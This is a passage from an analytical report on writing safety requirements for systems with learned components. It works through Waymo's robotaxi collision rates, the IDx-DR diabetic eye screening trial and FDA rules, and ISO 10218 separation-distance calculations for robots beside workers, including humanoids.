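More recent figures lack a human baseline. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles Waymo's disclosures to the California regulator, gives 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips for the last quarter of 2025, an increase of 0.9. Waymo completed about 3.7 million trips that quarter, so the rate represents roughly 260 collisions, few enough that the increase could be due to chance. The rate does not show who caused the collisions or how serious they were. It is also per trip instead of per mile, so a fleet that makes longer trips will look worse even if it drives equally well.

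The San Francisco power cut happened in that same quarter, yet the share of ride requests that Waymo fulfilled rose by 0.2 percentage points, to 95.5 per cent. One bad evening hardly affects a three-month average, and a car that stands still in front of an ambulance does not add to the collision count. A regulator who saw only these two figures would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Narrower conditions, clearer rules

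Developers can make the problem easier by restricting the car's operational design domain (ODD). *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one of two options when an assumption about an AI system turns out to be false. Developers can narrow the scope until the assumption holds again, or change the method to handle the new conditions.

Waymo used both options after the power cut. It changed its software, and when it resumed service the next day, it excluded areas that still had no electricity. If a car never enters a blackout, nobody needs to specify how it should behave there. But cars already on the road when the power fails still need a rule for getting out, because the ODD changes around them.

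A very narrow ODD allows a very precise requirement. For example, a driverless shuttle might circle a private business park at 15 kilometres per hour, with a lay-by every 100 metres and a tow truck at the gate. Its operator could write: "After any fault, the shuttle stops in the next lay-by within 30 seconds, and staff remove it within 15 minutes." The shuttle covers 100 metres in 24 seconds, so the first limit is achievable, and an inspector can check both limits with a stopwatch. The lay-bys keep the road clear, and the shuttle needs no software to judge whether a stopping place is safe.

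The same sentence is useless for a robotaxi in San Francisco, where there may be no free space for half a mile and the tow truck may be stuck in the same traffic. A version that suits both vehicles would have to read something like "the vehicle stops where it neither endangers nor obstructs anyone while it remains there". Every operator could agree to that, but an inspector could not test it without knowing the street, the traffic and the likely time until help arrives.

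Narrowing the ODD can also postpone work instead of saving it. A company that starts with a few streets will want to add more, and its evidence may not cover them. Ullrich and colleagues note that further training for a particular task changes a model's internal weights and makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. When the California regulator asked whether operators should submit a new attestation for certain changes to their ODD, Waymo opposed the idea, arguing that established operators had already demonstrated on-road experience. That argument is reasonable if the software stays the same and the new streets resemble the old ones. But if the company has retrained its models for the new area, some of that experience comes from a system it no longer uses.

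## An autonomous test for diabetic eye disease: what accuracy is enough

A retinal test can work under much narrower conditions than a robotaxi. IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, looks for one disease in one group of patients with one model of camera. If "be accurate enough" can be a complete requirement for any autonomous system, it should be one for IDx-DR.

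Diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness, but treatment works best when doctors find it early. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore) as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine. "Autonomous" means that no clinician has to read the photographs of the eye. At a family doctor's practice, a staff member takes two pictures of each eye and sends them to a server. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the doctor is then told either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months. If the pictures are too poor, the program gives neither answer.

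### How the trial defined accuracy

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the program at ten American primary care practices between January and July 2017. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes, aged 22 or older, who had no symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before their four hours of training.

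To check the program's answers, a certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each patient's eyes with a different camera, and also took a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded the pictures and scans without seeing the program's answers. The program had to detect "more than mild" disease in at least one eye, which meant retinopathy above a fixed grade or swelling in the central retina.

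The trial used three measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test refers. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. Imageability is the share of patients for whom the program gives any answer.

| Measure | Target set in advance | Value the trial had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
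| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Imageability | 80% | – | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

Complete results were available for 819 patients. The program referred 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The percentages in the table differ slightly from those these raw counts give because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model also corrected for the patients with high blood sugar whom the researchers had recruited to obtain enough cases.

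The program met all three targets, but the evidence for sensitivity is weaker than that suggests. The statistical test only had to show that sensitivity was above 75 per cent, and the confidence interval extends below the target of 85. For the interval's lower end to reach 85 per cent at the same observed sensitivity, the trial would have needed almost 890 patients with the disease, or about 4,400 participants if one in five had it. Abràmoff and colleagues explain the targets by expected enrolment and regulatory requirements, and do not derive them from the number of missed cases that patients could tolerate.

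The company that made IDx-DR paid for the trial, which is a reason for caution. However, the FDA advised on the design, and an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

Whether 87.2 per cent is a good result depends on the comparison. An almost identical version had reached 97 per cent in the laboratory, but in earlier studies ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had found only 33, 34 or 73 per cent of cases, measured against the same grading standard. The trial figure was lower than the laboratory figure partly because the trial defined a correct answer more strictly. In the laboratory, the expert readers had judged the same pictures as the program, whereas in the trial they had better pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina.

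Even with the better pictures, the expert readers recognised swelling at the very centre of the retina in only six of the 19 patients whose thickness scans showed it. (The program referred 16 of the 19.) Anyone who sets an accuracy requirement therefore also has to choose the examination used to decide who is ill.

### The same test in two districts

Suppose two districts each use the program to screen 10,000 people with diabetes. In the first, 20 per cent have the disease, close to the 19.4 per cent among trial patients whom the researchers had not recruited for high blood sugar. In the second, 2 per cent have it. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both districts, the results are as follows.

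| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct referrals | 1,744 | 174 |
| Missed cases | 256 | 26 |
| Needless referrals | 744 | 911 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 70% | 16% |
| Share of "screen again" answers that are correct | 96.6% | 99.7% |

With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for the share of patients who have the disease, the share of correct referrals is

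Se · p / (Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p))

When the disease becomes rarer, the first term shrinks and the second grows slightly, so false alarms make up most of the referrals.

The component behaves the same way in both districts but delivers a different service. In the first district, a referral means the patient probably has the disease, and the doctor has good reason to press for an early appointment. In the second, five out of six referred patients do not have it, so the test is a coarse filter before the real diagnosis. A requirement that at least half of all referrals be correct would accept the program in the first district and reject it in the second.

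Sensitivity and specificity also vary from place to place. In the trial, specificity was 89.5 per cent before the correction for the extra high-risk patients and 90.7 per cent after it. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* reviews a different system, which was tested on ten external sets of images. Its score for separating diseased from healthy eyes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.889 to 0.983. The review points to differences in cameras, image quality and the definition of disease that needs referral. A manufacturer therefore cannot expect one accuracy figure to hold in every clinic.

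### Missed cases against needless referrals

Many diagnostic programs compute a score and refer every patient above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off finds more cases but also sends more healthy people to the specialist. Suppose a lower cut-off gave a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent (invented figures). In the first district, it would find 156 more cases and cause 856 more needless referrals, or about 5.5 for each extra case. In the second, it would find about 16 more cases and cause 1,049 more needless referrals, or 67 for each extra case.

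The cautious setting is therefore worthwhile in the first district if a missed case is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless referral, and in the second only if it is more than 67 times as bad. How much worse a missed case actually is cannot be calculated from accuracy figures, because it depends on how fast the disease progresses, how well treatment works, and how much a needless visit burdens the patient and the clinic.

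The calculation may not hold if specialists cannot see every referred patient. Suppose those in the second district can see 1,500. The original setting produces 1,085 referrals, which is within that limit. The cautious setting produces 2,150, so 650 people have to wait, including some whose disease only the cautious setting detected. The higher sensitivity can then also delay treatment for patients whom the original setting would have found.

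The FDA considered these consequences when it authorized IDx-DR. In its decision summary, which the firm Innolitics has republished as *IDx-DR*, the FDA treats a needless referral as a minor risk because people with diabetes should see an eye specialist once a year anyway. It accepts some missed cases because the disease usually progresses slowly and the next screening gives another chance to find it. The trial supports this view, since the program missed only one of the 38 patients whose photographs showed disease that already threatened their sight.

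A patient whom the program misses today would probably be missed again tomorrow, because its misses are unlikely to be independent. In a separate study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each with two cameras, and for 23 of them the program gave the same answer every time. If misses were independent, with a probability of 12.8 per cent on each test, only 1.6 per cent of cases would escape two tests in a row, but the true figure is probably higher. Screening again after a year helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to see by then.

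It also helps only if the patient returns. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. The FDA's acceptance of missed cases rests partly on the assumption that patients come back, which is false for many of them. In Jackson's terms, this assumption is a statement about the environment.

### From the trial to the clinic

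Poor photographs were a problem even under trial conditions. About a third of patients needed more than one attempt, and nearly a quarter needed drops to widen their pupils. The program gave no answer for 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease. Doctors are instructed to retest or refer such patients, which is a sensible safe state if the patients can get to a specialist.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Google researchers Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used the company's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. They found that local social and environmental factors affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. The clinics needed help because nurses made the first assessment of each photograph and, the researchers noted, their ability to do so varied.

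Such factors can weaken a good laboratory result. In a hypothetical clinic, nurses cannot darken the room, so patients' pupils stay narrow and the photographs come out dim. The program, which finds 95 per cent of cases in good pictures, rejects one picture set in five. Rejecting dim pictures is correct, but these patients must then travel to a hospital, and half never go. Even if the hospital misses nobody, a patient with the disease has only an 86 per cent chance of being diagnosed (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5). Installing a lamp or curtain, or running a bus to the hospital, could raise this figure more than improving the model would.

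Later results from Thailand were more encouraging. In a national programme with 7,651 eligible patients at nine primary care sites, a deep-learning system found 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, with a specificity of 95.4 per cent, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that retina specialists who read the same patients' images found 84.8 per cent of these cases, with almost the same specificity, but warns that large programmes must take workflows and social and environmental factors into account.

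Immediate results may matter more than a few points of accuracy. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes ACCESS, a randomized trial among young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an autonomous test during their diabetes appointment completed the eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of those given a conventional referral and education. If attendance is unrelated to who is ill, even a perfect specialist would find only 22 per cent of cases at that rate of attendance. A test with a sensitivity of 87 per cent that everybody takes would find about four times as many. Patients with abnormal results must still see a specialist, and only 64 per cent of those in the autonomous group did. In Rwanda, telling patients immediately about an AI-based referral, rather than having them wait for human graders, raised attendance from 39.6 to 51.5 per cent.

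By 2026, autonomous retinal screening was an established product. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's claim that IDx-DR was used at more than 1,000 clinics, and notes that the manufacturer, rather than the clinician, accepts liability by contract, which is unusual. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the maker of a competing system, AEYE-DS, report three prospective studies of that system with over 1,200 patients.

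Neither the number of clinics nor a trial before launch shows how many cases the tests miss in daily use. Missed cases are also hard to discover in routine practice, because nobody reads the pictures of patients whom the program clears. False alarms come to light because specialists examine the patients it refers. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the lack of continual feedback as a drawback of removing clinicians. A clinic could recover some of this feedback by sending a random sample of cleared patients' pictures to an expert.

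### Is healthcare one application?

The working group's argument implied that naming an application domain would make it possible to define failure, but healthcare is too broad a domain for this. Even products for retinal screening differ in what they detect. IDx-DR detects disease that is more than mild, while its competitor EyeArt, according to FDA documents, also reports separately whether the disease threatens sight. A doctor can use EyeArt's second result to decide who needs an urgent appointment, so an error in that result has a different consequence from an error by IDx-DR. The sepsis adviser to which engineers applied AMLAS differs even more, because a clinician decides whether to follow its advice.

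An automated insulin pump has even less in common with a retinal test. It reads a glucose sensor under the patient's skin every few minutes and adjusts the flow of insulin, often while the patient sleeps. If the sensor reads too high and the pump acts on that reading, the patient may receive too much insulin and lose consciousness. If the pump suspends delivery, blood sugar rises, and after some hours without insulin a patient with type 1 diabetes can develop a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Stopping is therefore not a safe state for the pump. One fallback is a preset background rate with an alarm, but even that rate can be too high after exercise or too low during an infection. The retinal test can withhold its answer for a week with little harm in most cases, but the pump's developers have to state how long each fallback remains acceptable, and for which patients.

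### How the US regulator divides the work

The FDA does not try to write one accuracy requirement for healthcare. It divides its rules among three levels.

| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General controls | Medical devices in general | Keeping records and complaint files |
| Special controls | One type of device, here retinal diagnostic software | Measuring accuracy in a clinical study; testing the effect of different users and cameras |
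| Intended use | One product | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy; the Topcon NW400 camera |

The general controls include rules that apply to very different products. eCFR's *Title 21*, the continuously updated online text of the relevant federal regulations, requires even the maker of a printed eye chart to keep complaint files.

The special controls for retinal software, in force in August 2026, are more specific. Manufacturers must measure sensitivity, specificity and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, with a confidence interval for each. They must test the software under the expected conditions of use, train its operators, and check whether the training works. They must also analyse hazards and manage cybersecurity vulnerabilities. But the regulation sets no minimum for any measure of accuracy. It covers a whole class of products,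 and most of the details must still be specified for each one.

The regulation's reference to retinal images limits its legal scope, but most of these controls would also make sense for other applications. For example, the rule that developers must not treat several samples from one patient as independent without justification would suit a skin cancer test equally well. With "patient" changed to "street", it would also suit a pedestrian detector.

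The intended use specifies the disease, the patients and the camera, which the template does not, and so serves much the same purpose as an ODD. The FDA could judge 87 per cent sufficient because it knew that the patients had no symptoms, that the disease usually progressed slowly and that a specialist would examine everyone with a positive result. The same figure might have been unacceptable for patients who had already noticed a loss of vision. The authorization covers only adults, and the benefits that ACCESS found among young people do not by themselves extend it to them.

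This division saves later manufacturers some work. The FDA had to create the device type for IDx-DR, but it has since cleared products from AEYE Health and other companies as "substantially equivalent", according to its *TPLC* database. Each new product still needs its own evidence, and a new camera may need it too. When the maker of IDx-DR adapted its software to a cheaper handheld camera, the system had to work with one picture per eye instead of two, and the pictures had less contrast and showed less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the company ran a new prospective study at eight practices in 2023.

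### Updating a model without starting again

Requiring a new submission for every retrained model would discourage manufacturers from correcting known weaknesses. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the original product. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued in August 2025 to replace a final version from December 2024. It recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effect on benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

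Suppose a maker wants to retrain a retinal test on more pictures of patients with cataracts. In the IDx-DR trial, clouded lenses led to more photography attempts. In its plan, the maker might commit to trying the retrained version on 1,000 new patients and releasing it only if the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity stays above 80 per cent and specificity falls by no more than two percentage points. These limits are invented, and appropriate ones depend on the disease and the patients. But a requirement to set the limits before seeing the results would suit any learned component, including a robotaxi's pedestrian detector.

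Other regulators are moving towards the same approach. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published guidance on such plans for all medical software, with or without AI. The FDA's August 2024 guidance for devices without AI was still a draft in September 2026.

All these plans assume that the intended use stays essentially the same, with some room for exceptions. For moderate-risk devices, which include retinal software, the FDA's draft would let a plan add a compatible device, and Medmarc says the AI guidance largely follows the draft on such questions. A plan might therefore allow another camera. A manufacturer could hardly use a plan to turn a retinopathy test into a glaucoma test, because the original evidence concerns a different disease.

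The approach becomes harder to apply when a product has no narrow task. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Such devices may accept open-ended questions and vary their answers, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency thinks this makes their intended use harder to confine. The FDA is considering evaluating these devices in a similar way to how hospitals assess and credential physicians. It also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Comments are due by 19 October 2026.

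## Robots beside people in factories: distance and stopping time

An industrial robot arm harms people more directly than a missed diagnosis does, by hitting or squeezing them. The harm from a missed diagnosis depends on the disease, the patient and when the next appointment is, but engineers can describe the harm from a robot arm in newtons, metres and seconds. These units mean the same in a bakery as in a car plant, so factories seem a promising place to look for one complete requirement that fits every application.

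The main standard for these robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer delivers it. Part 2 covers the robot application, which is the arm with its gripper, workpieces, program and surroundings. Part 2 also incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who applies them is now legally presumed to meet the EU safety requirements they cover.

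Even in this narrow field, the committee tied safety to the application. ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" in Part 2 because developers can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot. The introduction contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is a small but harmful load, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. An arm that is safe when carrying the tissues can burn someone with the bolt at the same speed and strength.

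### Limits on force and pressure

Apart from letting a worker guide the robot by hand, the standard offers two main ways to protect people working near the robot. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops before anyone can touch it. Power and force limiting allows contact, but only if it is too gentle to injure anyone.

Force limits apply mainly to broad contact, such as with a padded arm, and pressure limits matter most for edges and corners. Suppose an arm pushes against a worker with 100 newtons. The pressure is 5 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 20 square centimetres, but 1,000 through the corner of a metal sheet with an area of 0.1 square centimetres. The integrator, the company that installs the robot, therefore has to check the contact again when the gripper picks up a different part.

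The limits also depend on whether the body part can move away. ISO calls a contact "transient" if the body part can recoil, and "quasi-static" if the robot can clamp it against something else. A push against a hand in open air is transient. If someone puts a table behind the hand, the same push can become quasi-static and a different limit applies, even though the robot and its program have not changed.

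The contact limits transfer unusually well between applications because they describe parts of the human body, whose sensitivity does not depend on the factory. Their scientific basis is less settled than their precise units suggest. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the values to change in future editions, and its bibliography lists a University of Mainz study of pain sensitivity. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that recent biomechanical studies have examined the measurement method critically. The 2025 standard gives the contact limits in an informative annex, which offers guidance, but its annex on separation distance is normative, which means it contains requirements.

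### Calculating the distance

The separation distance has to cover everything that can bring the person and the robot together between the moment somebody comes too close and the moment the robot stands still. Fraunhofer's *User Manual* (2021), written for a program that helps planners lay out robot cells, gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

For example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

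| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's braking distance | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored zone before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m for all three allowances together |
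| Z_d | Error in the measured position of the person | |
| Z_r | Error in the position of the robot | |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.09 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's own movement. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the speed used for this cell, 1.6 metres per second, as the standard walking speed for machinery in general, with 2.0 metres per second for arms and hands. Statements about the environment that a whole sector can share are rare. This one holds because the standard covers only workplaces where the public is excluded or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. A person running at 3 metres per second would need a separation of 1.65 metres.

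### What the layout requires of a detector

Suppose the integrator replaces the conventional sensor with an ML component that detects people in camera images, and this adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time. The person covers another 0.32 metres in that time and the robot another 0.20, so the separation distance grows by 0.52 metres to 1.61. For an arm with a reach of 0.8 metres, the protected circle grows from about 11 to 18 square metres. If the plant lacks the space, the robot must slow to 0.48 metres per second to keep the original distance, assuming it brakes equally hard.

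The calculation also works in reverse. If the nearest walkway is D metres from the robot's moving parts, the longest permissible reaction time is

T = (D − 0.83) / 2.6

The 0.83 metres covers the allowances, the braking distance and the person's movement during braking. The 2.6 metres per second is the combined speed of the person and the robot. If a cell has only 0.83 metres available, no detector is fast enough at this robot speed.

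The layout also affects how often the detector may miss a person, because a detector that misses someone in one picture may still find them in the next. Suppose it takes a picture every 0.05 seconds and needs another 0.05 seconds to process each one. A person approaches 20 times an hour, and the robot may fail to stop in time at most once in a million hours, the upper limit of performance level d. The rest of the system still needs 0.1 seconds. If misses in successive pictures are independent, the detector must meet the following limits.

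| Distance to the walkway | Time left for the detector | Pictures it can use | Permitted misses per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 m | 0.10 s | 1 | 1 in 20 million |
| 1.48 m | 0.15 s | 2 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 1.61 m | 0.20 s | 3 | 1 in 270 |

With an extra 26 centimetres of distance, a requirement that nobody could realistically test becomes one that a few thousand pictures could support. But successive misses are seldom independent. A detector that misses a grey jacket against a grey wall will probably miss it again 0.05 seconds later. In the worst case, the second and third pictures add nothing, and the permitted miss rate returns to 1 in 20 million.

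Aviation engineers use the same kind of derivation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts from an analysis of a taxiing aircraft in which the vision system may miss a certain airport sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. It derives the permitted miss rate per picture from this limit and the number of pictures needed to confirm a sign. The method applies to both airports and factories, but engineers must calculate the result separately for each airport sign or robot cell.

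A fixed worst-case distance can also interrupt work that poses no danger. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute needless stops to conservative assumptions such as a constant human speed. They use the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot will come while the robot stops. The version of their controller that mainly adjusted the robot's speed deviated from the planned path 63 per cent less, on average, than the other version.

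Planners can also reduce interruptions by adapting the layout. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field and a wider warning field. The robot stops if anyone enters the protective field, and its speed rises steadily with distance across the warning field. With boundaries at 1.09 and 2.09 metres, it would run at half speed when somebody stood 1.59 metres away. A camera records where people stand over time, and the software proposes new settings for that cell, which planners can compare on cost, cycle time and space. These records can show where floor space is most useful, but a visitor who walks where nobody has stood before still needs the full distance.

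### Machine learning inside the safety function

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026), learned components help decide when a robot arm must stop. Two cameras film the workspace, one network locates the joints of the worker's body, and a second predicts where those joints will move next. At every control step, the software plans a short movement followed by a complete stop. The robot carries out this plan only if the arm cannot reach the predicted positions of the worker's body before it stops. Otherwise, the robot continues with the last plan that passed this check, which also ends in a stop.

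A conventional version of this check assumes the worker might move at 2 metres per second in any direction. Thumm and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, a statistical method that surrounds each predicted joint position with a margin for error. For each recording not used to train the network, they divide the actual error by the uncertainty the network estimated. With 999 recordings and a permitted error rate of 1 per cent, they would take the 990th smallest of these ratios. If that ratio is 3, an estimated uncertainty of 2 centimetres gives a sphere of radius 6 centimetres. If a box hides the worker's elbow and the uncertainty rises to 10 centimetres, the radius becomes 30 centimetres.

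The resulting regions were 7.6 times smaller in volume than those of the conventional model, which leaves the robot more room to work. However, the guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the recordings, so a monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs and the software replaces them with positions from an earlier prediction. This reduced interruptions by 24 per cent.

Thumm and colleagues calculate a rate of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999 per cent confidence. This is just below the limit for performance level d, and they call it "necessary but not sufficient" for that level. Demonstrating the rate directly would take about 12 million hours without a failure, so they estimate it from limited data on human motion.

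The figure also depends on how people use the cell. In the test conditions, a person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If the failure rate grows in proportion to this time, it would exceed the limit at 2.5 minutes. Frequency of exposure already helps determine which level a machine needs, so an integrator who also counts it in the failure rate could benefit twice from the same low exposure. The method assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so it does not yet cover a second person entering.

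Standards do not exclude this use of ML, but they provide little settled guidance on it. The safety researchers writing for KAN noted that the draft of technical report TR 5469 treated AI inside a safety function as highly critical. The worked-examples part of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

### A conventional guard around a learned controller

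An integrator can avoid most of these problems by using a neural network to steer the arm and an ordinary laser scanner to trigger the stop. The requirement could read: "Whatever program controls the machine, a separate safety function without learned components stops it before anyone can reach a dangerous part." This names no product or industry, and of the requirements for ML-based machines considered so far, it comes closest to one that every application could use as written.

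To meet the requirement, the integrator assumes the worst movement that the network could command and shows that the guard still stops the arm in time. The integrator must therefore be able to trust the stop and must know the stopping time for the arm's highest speed, heaviest load and most extended position, because the network could command all three at once. The robot could also speed up between detection and the start of braking, and the formula for moving hazards in the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes a term for this acceleration. If the acceleration is zero, the formula gives 0.25 metres for the robot in the example, the same as its reaction and braking distances together.

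The integrator must also know how far the danger extends, which can be beyond the arm's reach. If a part slips out of the gripper while moving horizontally at 3 metres per second, one metre above the floor, it lands about 1.35 metres away. Stopping the arm does not stop the part, so the cell needs a screen or a gripper that keeps its hold when its power fails.

Using a scanner to stop the arm when someone is near is unsuitable for tasks in which the worker has to touch the robot, such as holding a panel with it. The arm would stay stopped throughout the task, so the integrator has to rely on contact limits. Stopping may also not be enough after contact, because an arm that has clamped someone's hand against a table can keep it clamped. ISO 10218-2 therefore has a separate section on moving the robot without drive power. If the arm is mounted on a mobile platform, its danger zone moves with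 it, and the standard does not cover the hazards of that movement.

### A robot that falls when the power goes off

The guard also depends on a stopped machine being harmless. Cutting the power usually makes a conventional arm harmless, but a walking humanoid needs power to stay upright. Ding, Cui and colleagues call this difference the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The humanoid's safe state is standing still in balance, which it can maintain only while its balancing software keeps working.

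Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, tested the limits of conventional protection. In a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, a Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes between two stations along a conveyor. A light curtain monitored the open side. When somebody interrupted the light or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller outside the robot sent a wireless command to the robot's own computer, which made the balancing software halt the robot and keep it standing. The robot also had to stand still if the wireless connection failed.

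Engineers can rate the equipment outside the robot by established methods. In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, the parts that detect the problem and decide to stop contribute about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, well below the limit for performance level e, the strictest level. The design then uses two switches to cut the power, which the humanoid cannot do. It relies instead on its own computer and balancing software. Nobody has established a failure rate for these, so the complete stop function has no performance level, and Ding and colleagues do not claim one. Siemens makes the kind of equipment they used outside the robot, but that equipment cannot fix the gap they describe inside it.

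The humanoid thus removes the separation that made the guard useful. The stop command must pass through the software that moves the robot, and that software may be what has failed. Stopping is also harder to predict mid-step, when the robot stands on one leg. Ding and colleagues describe another approach, in which a neural network predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before the robot loses that ability. They object that this gives a degree of confidence instead of a guarantee that could support certification.

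A plant could restore the conventional rule by giving the robot more space. If a humanoid 1.3 metres tall fell sideways from the middle of a cell 1.5 metres wide, it could reach 0.55 metres beyond the edge. If the fence stood beyond that range, cutting the power would endanger only the robot. But this gives up much of the reason for buying a humanoid, which IEEE (2025) describes as having a single machine for environments designed for people. According to the same report, most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable without active balancing.

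Companies have begun industrial pilots before a suitable standard exists. Ding and colleagues name pilots with Agility's Digit, Apptronik's Apollo and robots from Figure. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026, it was still a committee draft under consultation. ISO intends this part to cover the robot and a later part to cover its integration into applications, the same division as in ISO 10218. Each plant would therefore still have to work out what the robot may do beside its workers, even after Part 1 is finished.

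### The work that each new cell repeats

ISO gives no complete list of significant hazards for robot applications, because the sources of these hazards are "frequently unique to each robot application". An integrator who installs the same arm in two cells has to assess both. Some of this work is data collection. According to Fraunhofer, manufacturers usually give braking times and distances for three speeds, three loads and three arm extensions, which makes 27 combinations for each joint. Planners normally have to type in the values by hand. Fraunhofer's program calculates the distance for one sensor at a time, so a cell with different sensors at two entrances needs two simulations.

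The 2025 standard reduces some of the work by supplying default performance levels. IBF Solutions reports that the previous edition required level d for all safety-related control functions. The new edition gives each function its own default, such as level c for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop that a scanner triggers. Very weak robots have lower requirements, usually level b. An integrator may choose a different level, but this requires a more comprehensive risk assessment and more documentation. A generic standard can thus set provisional requirements and demand extra work only for unusual applications.

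The remaining work can still be substantial for a plant that changes its products often. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reassessment takes one engineer four days and each of 30 cells gets a new task twice a year. The reassessments would then take 240 working days a year, slightly more than one full-time job. A flexible robot can make this worse, because it may learn a new task in an afternoon while the assessment still takes four days.

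ISO is also trying to write requirements common to industrial and service robots. The working draft, ISO/WD 25874, excludes industrial robots covered by ISO 10218, service robots covered by ISO 13482, medical devices, military robots and several other groups. Its requirements would therefore apply mainly to robots that existing standards do not cover. ISO 13482, whose revision is close to publication, has its own requirements for physical contact. Service robots may meet people of any age or ability, including care-home residents whose skin tears easily and children who run much faster than 1.6 metres per second.

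## Security: who attacks, and what must be protected

The separation distance around a robot arm protects people who come too close by accident. An intruder on the plant's network can defeat this protection by secretly doubling the arm's speed. In the earlier example, an arm moving at 1 metre per second needed 1.09 metres of separation. At 2 metres per second, with the same brakes, it needs 2.12 metres, but the scanner still triggers the stop at 1.09 metres.

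IFIP Working Group 10.4 wrote only that its conclusion about dependability "likely holds" for security too. An argument for that claim can start from the policy and the attacker that any security requirement presupposes.

### The argument the working group left out

In the definition of security, "unauthorized" refers to a policy on who may do what. If the delivery robot opens its lid in response to a radio message, that is correct service when the customer sent the message and a security failure when a thief did. It is less clear whether the lid should open for the customer's neighbour or a police officer, and someone who knows what the robot is for has to decide. The group's argument about failure applies here too, with the policy in place of correct service.

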